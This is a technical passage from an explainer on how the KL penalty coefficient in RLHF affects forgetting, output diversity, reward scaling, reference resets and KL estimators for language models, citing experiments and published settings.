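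These experiments support the view that on-policy training is gentler, but they provide little evidence about $\beta$ because Chu and colleagues compared training methods, not coefficients. They tested models on the same task under a new rule, not on unrelated abilities. Their reinforcement learning also began from a model that had some supervised fine-tuning. When they started from a model with far too much fine-tuning, reinforcement learning could not restore its performance under the new rule. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that, in some settings, supervised fine-tuning of small models on a stronger model's responses can match or beat reinforcement learning.

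### When a small coefficient is likely to matter

InstructGPT was also trained on its own responses, with a KL penalty, yet it forgot more than later models trained without one. Training length does not obviously explain the difference. InstructGPT's runs used about 256,000 responses, while the longest run by Chen and colleagues used about 130,000.

The reward is a more likely explanation. When a check gives 1 for a correct answer, the pressure to change stops once the policy is always right, which may take only a nat or two of drift. A reward model, however, can always score one correct answer above another for its tone, length or layout, so the policy can keep gaining by moving further. As an earlier section showed, if the scores follow a normal distribution, the best policy's KL divergence is proportional to $1/\beta^2$, so it grows without limit as $\beta$ shrinks.

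The tests also used different baselines. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a model that had only learned to predict text, whereas the later studies started with models that already followed instructions. Those models needed less change in their general way of answering, and any losses from that change had occurred before the studies began.

A small $\beta$ is therefore a greater risk to other abilities when a reward model supplies the score, because the model can drift much further in that case. This is an inference from separate experiments. Of the studies described here, only the InstructGPT study varied the coefficient with a learned reward and then tested unrelated abilities, and its result mainly shows that a large coefficient is a poor way to fix forgetting.

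### Loss of variety

A model can also lose abilities on the task it is being trained on. If it used to produce several kinds of good answers and now produces only one, its average score may be higher, but it is less useful for writing stories or for solving a problem by sampling many attempts. Dymetman notes that models trained with right-or-wrong rewards sometimes solve fewer problems than the original model when both get many attempts.

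Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured the diversity of LLaMA-7B models' summaries of Reddit posts. They generated 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and compared their wording, their meaning and how often they contradicted one another. Wording and meaning varied much less after PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05 than after supervised fine-tuning, but the rate of contradictions did not change. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike, a mild form of mode collapse.

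Kirk and colleagues then tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. As the coefficient rose, summaries of the same post became less varied, and their quality generally got worse. The loss of variety was unexpected, because a larger coefficient should keep the model closer to the supervised model, which was more varied.

The best policy at $\beta=1$ should be close to the supervised model, so training probably did not reach that policy. Kirk and colleagues do not explain the result. Their error bars measure variation between posts, so we can't tell from them whether repeated runs would give the same order.

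Other work finds the expected trade-off between variety and performance. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B at a range of coefficients and counted distinct solutions with the same automatic checks that supplied the reward. Higher coefficients preserved more variety, but the model solved fewer problems when given eight attempts at each. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that variety declines continuously without a KL penalty. If the original model is reasonably capable, adding a penalty preserves some variety but lowers training accuracy.

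### Why training narrows the policy

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward narrows a policy even when several solutions earn the same reward. For example, suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. In the simplest form of gradient training, described earlier, the push on each answer is proportional to its current probability, so the more common correct answer gains probability faster and its lead widens.

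If we follow these equations until the model is right 99% of the time, the first answer has a probability of 95% and the second only 4%. The filtered model would have kept their original ratio of three to one, and so would the exact optimum under a KL penalty, as explained earlier.

However, the incentive to preserve variety is very weak. At 99% accuracy, the narrow policy's KL divergence is only about 0.16 nats greater than that of a policy with the original ratio. At $\beta=0.05$, this lowers the reward by 0.008, while a correct answer adds 1. The penalty favours variety in principle, but a small coefficient may do little to preserve it during a normal run.

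The problem is worse when the model cannot represent the ideal distribution, so training must produce a different one. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies for a problem with three correct answers. One is right 93% of the time and keeps nearly the ideal mix of correct answers, while the other is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of its responses. Their KL divergences from the reference policy are 0.44 and 1.22 nats, so the narrow policy scores higher on the penalised objective whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.064, a range that includes the common RLHF setting of 0.05.

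These examples involve equal rewards. When rewards differ, even the exact optimum is narrow at a small $\beta$, as *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues. This applies to good responses as much as to exploits.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) traces the problem to reverse KL divergence, which penalizes a policy only slightly for missing some of the good responses. Forward KL would make the policy cover all of them, but it requires samples from the ideal distribution, which are hard to obtain. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a compromise that applies a forward KL penalty only to correct responses. The policy can then drop the reference policy's mistakes without penalty while keeping its range of correct answers. In the paper's experiments, this gave a better balance between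 learning and retaining abilities than the usual penalties did.

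## Why does a strong penalty leave the model almost unchanged?

With a large KL coefficient, the policy that maximises the objective is almost identical to the reference policy. Differences in score barely change the probabilities of responses, so good responses that were rare stay rare and common faults persist. Longer training does not help, because the objective itself sets this limit. The simplest remedy is a smaller coefficient. Another is a reference reset, which replaces the reference policy with the current policy during training.

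### How little the odds change

At the optimum, a difference in score of $\Delta r$ between two responses multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring one by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, relative to the original model. With $\beta=10$, a two-point difference multiplies the odds by only $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22, even though the reward model predicts that people would choose the higher-scoring response 88% of the time.

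If the scores for a prompt span $D$ points, the penalty also prevents any response's probability from rising or falling by more than a factor of $e^{D/\beta}$. For a range of five points and $\beta=10$, that factor is 1.65.

The table shows two invented cases. In the first, 1% of the reference policy's responses show a desirable behaviour and score two points higher than the rest. In the second, 30% have a fault and score two points lower than the rest.

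| $\beta$ | Factor for a two-point gap | Share with the good behaviour (1% at first) | Share with the fault (30% at first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.2% | 26% |
| 3 | 1.95 | 1.9% | 18% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 36% | 0.8% |
| 0.2 | 22,000 | 99.6% | 0.002% |

The good behaviour reaches half of all responses at $\beta=2/\ln 99$, or about 0.44. The threshold for exploits, derived earlier, has the same form. Both thresholds depend only on a response's score and rarity, so a coefficient that suppresses a rare exploit also suppresses an equally rare improvement with the same score.

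Training takes about as long with a strong penalty, even though the model changes little. In one of their mathematics experiments, Ackermann and colleagues spent 7.4 seconds per step generating responses and only 0.06 seconds updating the policy. Generation takes just as long when a strong penalty cancels most of what the policy could learn from the responses.

### The gain when $\beta$ is large

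For large $\beta$, two short formulas give the size of the change. As an earlier section showed, the average proxy reward rises at a rate of $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ as $1/\beta$ increases from zero, where the best policy is the reference policy. If the variance stays roughly constant over this small change, the total gain is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\beta}.$$

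The KL divergence follows from the balance between reward and penalty. At the optimum, a small further move must add as much penalty as reward, so each extra point of reward comes with $1/\beta$ extra nats. The divergence therefore grows at a rate of $\mathrm{Var}(r)/\beta$ as $1/\beta$ increases. Adding this up from zero gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{2\beta^2}.$$

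Doubling a large coefficient therefore halves the gain. True quality changes by about $\mathrm{Cov}(q,r)/\beta$, so it also barely moves, whether the reward model is good or bad.

The variance here is in the reward across responses to the same prompt. If a reward model scores every answer to an easy question highly and every answer to a hard one poorly, the scores vary a lot overall, but the policy cannot use that variation to increase its reward because it does not choose the prompts.

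Both formulas are exact when scores are normally distributed, the case for which an earlier section gave the second formula. Multiplying a bell curve by $e^{r/\beta}$ shifts it without changing its width. With a variance of 1 and $\beta=10$, the average rises by 0.1 standard deviations and the KL divergence is 0.005 nats. A typical response moves from the 50th percentile of the reference policy's scores to the 54th. If both policies answer the same prompt, the trained one gets the higher score 53% of the time.

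In the earlier example with three responses, the reference policy's scores have a variance of 0.21. At $\beta=10$, the approximation predicts a gain in average proxy reward of 0.02 and a KL divergence of 0.001 nats, which match the exact values. At $\beta=1/3$, it predicts an average proxy reward of 0.93, but the true figure is 2.24 because the exploit makes up about a third of the output. The formulas are useful for recognising a penalty that is too strong, but not for finding the point where a weak one becomes dangerous.

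### Compared with picking the better of two

Even with only two responses per prompt, best-of-$n$ sampling changes the output far more than training at $\beta=10$. A response that outscores a fraction $u$ of the reference policy's responses then becomes $2u$ times as probable. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio gives the KL divergence:

$$\int_0^1 2u\,\log(2u)\,du=\log 2-\tfrac12\approx 0.19\text{ nats}.$$

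If scores are normally distributed, sampling two responses from the reference policy and keeping the higher-scoring one raises the average score by 0.56 standard deviations, more than five times the gain from training at $\beta=10$. A policy trained with the KL penalty would need a coefficient of about 1.8 to gain as much. The chosen response also outscores a fresh one from the reference policy two times out of three. This method doubles the compute needed to generate each answer but requires no reinforcement learning.

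No cleverer algorithm could get much more out of 0.005 nats. According to a general result in *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning in MDPs* (2018), a change of policy with a given KL divergence can shift the average of a normally distributed quantity by at most

$$\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}\cdot\mathrm{KL}}.$$

For a reward variance of 1 and a divergence of 0.005 nats, the limit on the gain in average reward is 0.1. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) applies limits of this kind to RLHF and shows that they depend on how rare extreme scores are under the reference policy. Rewards with a fixed range also have a limit proportional to the square root of the divergence. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a divergence of 0.005 nats can raise accuracy by at most 5 percentage points.

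These limits apply to any quantity, including true quality, which nobody can measure exactly. A very strong penalty therefore prevents large losses in true quality, but it also prevents large improvements.

### Reward against KL in practice

Ziegler and colleagues plotted reward against KL divergence for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 that they trained to write positive text. Because the reward came from a known classifier, they could estimate the highest possible reward at each KL divergence. They sampled many continuations from the reference policy and averaged their rewards, weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$.

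The estimated optimal reward and the reward of policies trained with PPO both rose with KL divergence. At a given divergence, PPO policies trained on 2 million continuations scored well below the estimated optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. A strong penalty keeps divergence small, which limits the reward a policy can reach, and a run of ordinary length may fall short of even that limit.

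The estimated curve covers only modest amounts of drift because the method needs roughly $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ samples, which is about 3,000 at 8 nats but nearly 500 million at 20. Policies that drifted beyond the range of the estimate earned still higher rewards, but their text was less natural.

Reward can rise fastest when the policy has barely drifted from the reference model. If scores are normally distributed, the first nat of drift can add up to 1.4 standard deviations of reward, and the next three nats together can add up to another 1.4. A penalty that holds the policy at a hundredth of a nat therefore prevents the improvements that require the least drift.

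A coefficient of 10 is extreme when rewards have a variance of 1. With rewards on that scale, Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts.

### Newer sweeps

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems with KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Among the runs that trained stably, larger coefficients gave lower scores, both in mathematics and on university-level physics, chemistry and biology questions. The stronger penalty therefore did not make up for lower mathematics scores by preserving other knowledge.

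The odds formula partly explains this result. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At $\beta=1$, even the exact optimum would raise a 30% success rate only to 54%, and a 5% success rate only to 12.5%. At $\beta=0.3$, the figures would be 92% and 60%.

At 0.1 or 0.05, however, the optimum would answer both problems correctly almost every time, so the formula cannot explain why 0.05 did better. A likely reason is that the optimum reaches a given success rate with the least possible drift, while a language model in real training also drifts in wording and layout. If a 1,000-token solution drifts by 0.01 nats per token, the penalty at $\beta=0.1$ is one point, as much as a correct answer earns.

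Other comparisons are smaller. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that a coefficient of 0.0001 worked better than 0.001. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested three values, and the middle one, 0.03, worked best. The largest constrained the updates more tightly, and the smallest gave less stable gains. That experiment also adjusted an exploration bonus whenever $\beta$ changed, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. InstructGPT's ratings were also poor at both extremes of the coefficient.

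### Signs in a training log

The clearest sign of an excessive penalty is a flat reward with a KL divergence near zero. The reward may still rise a little at first, because the policy starts out identical to the reference policy and the penalty doesn't push it in any direction until the two differ. With a large coefficient, the penalty then stops further progress after a tiny movement.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in two stages, with the original model as the reference policy throughout. The first stage used a coefficient of 0.001, and the second continued from the resulting model with either the same coefficient or no penalty. When the second stage kept the penalty, the KL divergence fell rapidly towards zero, and scores on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, did not improve significantly.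 The penalty was undoing changes from the first stage as well as preventing new ones. The developers trained their released models without a KL penalty at any stage.

A coefficient of 0.001 sounds weak, which shows why the number alone is a poor guide. (The next section explains how its effect depends on the scale of the reward and other settings.)

Very small KL divergences are also hard to read from a training log. At 0.005 nats, the log ratios of individual responses in the normal example have a standard deviation of 0.1, twenty times their average. If the reported KL divergence is the plain log ratio averaged over 256 responses, it will be negative about one time in five.

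The change is no easier to detect by reading the outputs. In the same example, someone who knew both policies' exact probabilities and saw one response could correctly guess which policy produced it only 52% of the time. People comparing the two policies would need about 1,250 judgements to detect a 53% win rate with reasonable confidence, even if they agreed perfectly with the reward model.

A learning rate that is too low can produce the same flat lines. If the scores are roughly normal, the large-$\beta$ formula helps to tell the two causes apart. One can sample several responses per prompt from the reference policy, measure the variance of their scores and calculate $\mathrm{Var}(r)/(2\beta^2)$. If the result is 2 nats and the measured divergence levels off near 2, the penalty probably stopped the policy. If the divergence stays at 0.01 instead, the policy is far from the optimum, and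 lowering $\beta$ is unlikely to help much.

### Reference resets

A fixed reference policy becomes more restrictive as training goes on, because the penalty depends on how far the policy has drifted since the start. Resetting the reference to the current policy brings the penalty back to zero and lets the policy move again.

If each round of training reaches its optimum, the effect of repeated resets is easy to calculate. The first round multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, and every later round multiplies the result by the same factor:

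$$\pi_1\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta},\qquad \pi_2\propto\pi_1\,e^{r/\beta}\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta},\qquad \pi_k\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{kr/\beta}.$$

The last expression is the optimum for a single round with a coefficient of $\beta/k$. Ten rounds at $\beta=10$, with a reset between rounds, therefore have the same optimum as one round at $\beta=1$. A two-point lead multiplies the odds by about 1.22 each round, and by $1.22^{10}$, or about 7.4, over all ten.

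Resets can hide how far the policy has moved. With normally distributed scores of variance 1, each of those ten rounds would end only 0.005 nats from its own reference policy, but the final policy would be 0.5 nats from the original model. The distance from the latest reference doesn't show this total change, so the distance from the original model is worth tracking too.

By this calculation, resets should have no advantage over a smaller coefficient, even in protecting against reward hacking. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on Reddit summarisation with Pythia 1B, comparing a run at $\beta=0.06$ with one at $\beta=0.3$ that reset the reference every 200 steps. Five rounds at 0.3 should be equivalent to training at 0.06. At step 1,200, after six rounds, the two runs had similar proxy rewards, roughly as the formula predicts, but the run with resets had a significantly higher gold score.

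They also tried lowering the coefficient in steps while keeping the original reference policy, so that each round had the same ideal solution as the corresponding round with resets. This worked better than a constant coefficient but not as well as resets. Since the ideal solutions were the same, the difference must come from how training moves toward them.

Ackermann and colleagues think that resets lead the policy to flatter regions, where small changes to its parameters have less effect on the reward. In their runs, the policy's gradients shrank late in each round, after the reward had stopped rising, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses. The next round then started from a policy that the reward model could score more reliably. Longer rounds generally helped, which fits this account. Their mathematical argument assumes continuous actions, but a language model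 chooses among discrete tokens, so the explanation is less certain than the measured improvement.

The improvement also depends on the task. The table compares win rates with and without resets in the two experiments from the earlier section on loosening the penalty.

| Task and model | KL penalty, fixed reference | KL penalty with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
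| Reddit summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| General instructions, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| General instructions, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| General instructions, Qwen 2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

Resets clearly helped three of the four summarisation models, but not the models trained on general instructions. Unequal tuning is unlikely to explain the largest gain, which was for Pythia 1B, because the researchers tried six coefficients without resets and five with them. They ran the whole process twice more for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on general instructions, training a new reward model each time. Resets did worse in one run (22.3% against 25.1%) and better in the other (42.4% against 38.5%).

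### Resets in long training runs

NVIDIA researchers had introduced these resets in 2025 as part of ProRL, a method for prolonged reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), their reason was simpler: training on problems with checkable answers stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated penalty comes to dominate the objective. ProRL also clears the optimiser's memory of earlier updates at each reset.

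*Scaling Up RL* (2025), another NVIDIA report on prolonged training, describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a coefficient of only 0.0001. The researchers reset the reference model when validation scores fell sharply or stopped improving. The first run became unstable and its scores declined towards the end. After a reset, the second run used the same settings and the scores improved again.

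In later runs, the researchers also added new training data, penalised responses that failed to end properly, doubled the number of responses per prompt and eventually doubled the maximum length. By the end, after about 16,000 GPU hours, average accuracy had risen by 14.7 percentage points on mathematics, 13.9 on coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

The second run is the best evidence for resets here, because the settings stayed the same. But the researchers reset the optimiser along with the reference policy, so either change could have restored progress. Ackermann and colleagues argue that an overgrown penalty is not the whole problem, because using a smaller coefficient from the start did not work as well as resets in their summarisation experiment. That experiment used a learned reward model, though. Rewards based on checkable answers contain less error for resets to avoid, so NVIDIA's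 simpler explanation may still be right for its own runs.

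## Why does no single value suit every training run?

A KL coefficient $\beta$ of 0.05 subtracts 0.05 reward points for each nat of drift from the reference model, so its effect depends on how widely the scores vary and how long the responses are. The effect also depends on how the software estimates and applies the penalty, and even runs with identical settings can drift by very different amounts. Some projects therefore choose a target KL divergence and adjust $\beta$ until the policy reaches it.

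### The scale of the reward

The best policy depends on the scores and the coefficient only through the ratio $r/\beta$. Suppose one response scores two points more than another and $\beta$ is 0.5. At the optimum, the odds in its favour rise by a factor of $e^{2/0.5}=e^4$, or about 55. If the reward model doubled all its scores, the factor would be $e^{4/0.5}=e^8$, or about 2,981. Halving $\beta$ and keeping the original scores gives the same factor, $e^{2/0.25}=e^8$.

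Reward models trained on the same data can differ in scale. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced OpenAI's work on Reddit summaries with Pythia models of three sizes. On the same test summaries, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.66 for the reward model with 1 billion parameters, 1.36 for the one with 2.8 billion and 1.91 for the one with 6.9 billion. All three sizes used a coefficient of 0.05. If scores are normally distributed, the best policy's KL divergence is proportional to their variance, so this coefficient would allow about twice as much drift with the largest reward model as with the middle one. (This is a rough figure, because part of the spread comes from differences between posts, which the policy cannot exploit.)

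Many projects only shift the scores, which doesn't change the balance between reward and penalty. For example, Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the human-written summaries to zero, and Huang and colleagues did the same.

The reward model's zero point does matter if some responses get a fixed score. Huang and colleagues gave −1 to any summary that lacked an end marker, because the reward model had learned to score only complete text. In one of their examples, the largest reward model scored a complete summary from the supervised model at −3.4, so the policy would have earned a higher reward by leaving the summary unfinished.

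*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* went further and fixed the reward variance at 1 as well. *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) describes a run that needed this correction. The policy had learned to earn high rewards with empty lines, random characters and incomplete word endings, and the KL divergence spiked. After the researchers rescaled the rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, training was stable but slow. If the original rewards had a standard deviation above 1, rescaling them had the same effect on the optimum as raising $\beta$.

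GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, then rescales their rewards by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. It adds the KL penalty separately, without rescaling it. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward before any such rescaling, so the two shrink or grow together, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*.

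Dividing the reward by its standard deviation $\sigma$ changes the balance between reward and penalty just as multiplying $\beta$ by $\sigma$ would. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a problem that the policy solves half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a coefficient of 0.1 acts like 0.05. For a problem it solves 2% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.14 and the same coefficient acts like 0.014. The penalty is therefore weakest on very hard and very easy problems, and its strength changes as the policy improves. If every response in a group earns the same reward, the rescaled reward is zero and only the penalty affects the policy.

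Rescaling causes a different problem when rewards are almost equal. Liu and colleagues give the example of four responses with rewards alternating between 0.99999 and 1.00001. Rescaling turns these rewards into −0.87 and +0.87, so a meaningless difference can outweigh the KL penalty. They suggest using a minimum standard deviation, such as 0.1.

### Response length

PPO normally sums the penalty over all the tokens in a response. Suppose a policy drifts by 0.1 nats per token and $\beta$ is 0.05. The penalty is then 0.27 points for a summary of 53 tokens, the limit in Huang and colleagues' experiments, and 5 points for a mathematical solution of 1,000 tokens, which is five times the typical reward for a correct answer. Reducing the solution's penalty to 0.27 points would require a $\beta$ of about 0.0027. This is probably partly why the reasoning projects in the previous section used coefficients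 of 0.001 and 0.0001.

An implementation can subtract $\beta$ times the average log ratio per token instead of the sum. The same $\beta$ then gives a much weaker penalty, because a coefficient of 0.05 on the average over 500 tokens equals a coefficient of 0.0001 on the sum. Averaging also rewards padding. If the policy extends a 100-token response with 100 tokens to which it and the reference policy assign the same probabilities, the total log ratio stays the same but the average halves.

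In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, GRPO's formula also averages over tokens, but the reward term is inside the same average as the penalty. Dividing by the length makes each token in a long response count for less, but it does not change the balance between reward and penalty within that response.

Dividing the KL divergence by the number of tokens makes runs easier to compare, but no single level is safe for every run. In a study of general instructions, described below, win rates were highest at about 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token. Stiennon and colleagues' successful policy had drifted 18 nats in summaries of at most 48 tokens, which is nearly 0.4 nats per token.

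### Published values

The table gives coefficients from several projects. The first four rows are mainly of historical interest because they cover models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 generations. One of these projects, OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), reports with unusual frankness that the researchers picked the coefficient "in an ad-hoc way" to reach a range of KL divergence that seemed reasonable to them.

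| Source | Year | Algorithm | Coefficient | Treatment of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | PPO | 0.1 for news summaries, 0.03 for Reddit summaries | Mean 0 and variance 1 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | PPO | 0.05 | Shifted so that human summaries average 0 |
| *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* | 2021 | PPO | Mostly 0.02, early runs also 0.01 and 0.03 | Shifted so that human summaries average 0 |
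| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | PPO | 0.02 | Shifted so that human responses average 0 |
| Huang and colleagues | 2024 | PPO | 0.05 | Shifted so that human summaries average 0 |
| Shah and colleagues | 2025 | REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline | 0.05 to 1, tested | 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one |
| Liu and colleagues | 2025 | GRPO | 0.5 | Divided by the group's standard deviation |

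A larger coefficient does not always mean a stricter penalty, because strictness also depends on how widely the reward scores vary. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.03 for Reddit summaries, and Huang and colleagues later used 0.05. The scores of Huang and colleagues' smallest reward model had a standard deviation of 1.66, and $0.05/1.66$ is 0.03, so by this rough measure the two penalties were equally strong.

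The repeated use of 0.05 also doesn't show that several groups found it best. Huang and colleagues were reproducing an earlier experiment and copied its settings, except for the learning rate. *REBEL* (2024) used the same value on the same Reddit task for PPO and several rival algorithms. Using one value makes the algorithms simpler to compare, but each might do better with its own.

### Adjusting the coefficient during training

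Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same coefficient but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. (A random seed determines chance elements of a run, such as which responses the policy samples.) In some experiments they therefore fixed a target divergence and let a simple controller vary $\beta$:

$$\delta=\min\Big(0.2,\ \max\Big(-0.2,\ \frac{K}{K^*}-1\Big)\Big),\qquad \beta_{\text{new}}=\beta+0.1\,\delta\,\beta.$$

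The controller measures the current divergence $K$ and expresses its difference from the target $K^*$ as a fraction of the target. It clips this error to at most 20% in either direction, which gives $\delta$, then raises $\beta$ if the policy has drifted too far and lowers it if the policy has not drifted far enough.

Suppose the target is 8 nats, which Ziegler and colleagues used for a small GPT-2, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the measured divergence is 10 nats, the error is $(10-8)/8=0.25$. Clipping reduces it to 0.2, and the new coefficient is $0.1\times(1+0.1\times0.2)=0.102$. At 8.4 nats, the error would be 0.05, which is below the clipping limit, and the coefficient would rise only to 0.1005.

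Each update changes $\beta$ by at most 2%, so one noisy measurement does little harm. At that maximum rate, $\beta$ doubles in about 35 updates, a small fraction of the run's roughly 1,950 batches (two million continuations in batches of 1,024).

The controller can lower $\beta$ too far early in training, though. The policy begins with a divergence of zero, so the error is at its lower limit and $\beta$ shrinks by 2% at every update. If the policy needs 100 updates to come within 20% of the target, $\beta$ will have fallen to 13% of its initial value by then, and the policy may overshoot the target before the controller can raise $\beta$ again.

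A controller of this kind largely removes the problem of reward scale. If the scores double, the policy drifts further, and the controller raises $\beta$ until the divergence is back on target. Holding divergence at a target is also a sensible way to compare runs, because Gao and colleagues found that true quality at a given divergence was the same whatever the coefficient.

Practitioners still have to choose the target divergence. Earlier sections showed that the divergence at which quality peaks depends on the reward model, the amount of preference data and the training method. The controller does not measure quality, so with a poor target it will hold the policy at the wrong distance from the reference model.

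### Three estimates of the divergence

As the first section explained, training code estimates the KL divergence from samples. Let $\ell$ be the log ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for a sampled response or token. The three usual estimates are

$$k_1=\ell,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12\,\ell^2,\qquad k_3=e^{-\ell}-1+\ell.$$

The first, $k_1$, is the plain log ratio used in the earlier sections. It can be negative, but $k_2$ and $k_3$ cannot. On average, $k_1$ and $k_3$ equal the true divergence and $k_2$ does not. In the first section's two-response example, where the probabilities moved from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, averaging $k_1$ or $k_3$ over the policy's responses gives the true 0.37 nats, but $k_2$ gives 0.28.

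$k_3$ can be far less noisy than $k_1$. If the policy has moved only to 0.55 and 0.45, the divergence is 0.005 nats, and single values have a standard deviation of 0.1 for $k_1$ and 0.0007 for $k_3$. At 0.9 and 0.1, however, $k_3$ is slightly noisier than $k_1$.

$k_3$ can be much less accurate than that. Liu and colleagues simulated a narrow bell curve drifting from a wide one, with a true divergence of 1.13 nats. In four trials of 10,000 samples each, the average of $k_1$ was always within 0.01 of the true value, while the average of $k_3$ ranged from 0.66 to 0.98. $k_3$ fell short because part of its true average comes from very rare samples with enormous values. A policy that has concentrated on a few kinds of response resembles the narrow curve, so $k_3$ is least reliable when the policy has drifted far, which is when the measurement matters most.

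### In the reward or in the loss

A good estimate of the divergence can still restrain the policy poorly. When the penalty is in the reward, the optimiser treats it as a fixed number for each response and makes responses with a large penalty less probable. When it is in the loss, the optimiser differentiates the estimate itself, so the same formula can push the policy in a different direction. The extreme case, described in the first section, is $k_1$ in the loss, where the average gradient is zero.

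Liu and colleagues prove that $k_1$ in the reward and $k_2$ in the loss have the same average gradient, which is the gradient of the true KL divergence. Both pull each sampled response back with a strength equal to its log ratio, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. With $k_3$ in the loss, as in GRPO, the strength is $1-\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$. The table applies these formulas to three invented tokens, treating each as a complete response. A positive pull makes the token less probable.

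| Policy's probability relative to the reference | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ | Pull from $k_1$ in the reward or $k_2$ in the loss | Pull from $k_3$ in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 0.18 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 times | 6.9 | 23.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| One twenty-fifth | −3.2 | 5.2 | 20.8 | −3.2 | −24 |

For small changes the two kinds of pull are nearly equal. On a token that has become a thousand times more probable, $k_3$ in the loss pulls only a seventh as hard as the other kind, and its pull never exceeds 1 however much more probable the token becomes. Gibberish consists largely of such tokens, so GRPO's usual penalty protects against it less than you would expect from the coefficient. But when the policy samples a token whose probability has fallen almost to zero, the penalty gives it a very large push.

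Shah and colleagues explain this imbalance by noting that putting $k_3$ in the loss amounts to minimising the forward KL divergence for each token, which mainly penalises the trained policy for giving low probability to tokens the reference policy is likely to write.

One study compared KL estimators, placed in either the reward or the loss, by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems. With $k_3$ in the reward, runs of both models collapsed partly or completely at every coefficient from 0.05 to 1. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss. After 250 steps at a coefficient of 0.05, Qwen's scores with $k_1$ in the reward were higher than with $k_3$ in the loss, by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on university science questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%.

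Another test supports the idea that the gradient is responsible. Using either estimate in both the reward and the loss gives a correct average gradient. After 150 steps with a coefficient of 0.1, every version with a correct average gradient outperformed the one that used $k_3$ only in the loss.

The same two combinations also helped when the policy learned from responses written by outdated copies of itself, a common way to speed up large training runs. At a coefficient of 0.005, they kept training stable where runs with no penalty became unstable. None of the usual versions has an exactly correct gradient for these responses. Liu and colleagues point out that the penalty needs a correction for the age of the responses, and implementations that put the penalty in the loss often omit this correction.

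Liu and colleagues' own experiments are less favourable to the correct gradient. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models with GRPO and a coefficient of 0.5, putting each estimate in the loss. The table shows average scores on mathematics and general reasoning tests.

| Penalty | Mathematics, 1.5 billion | General, 1.5 billion | Mathematics, 7 billion | General, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.0 | 3.3 | 19.0 | 15.4 |
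| None | 31.3 | 28.7 | 41.4 | 54.1 |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 30.9 | 25.3 | 41.8 | 51.5 |
| $k_2$ in the loss | 24.0 | 6.8 | 29.6 | 24.5 |
| $k_3$ in the loss | 24.1 | 8.3 | 31.4 | 25.5 |

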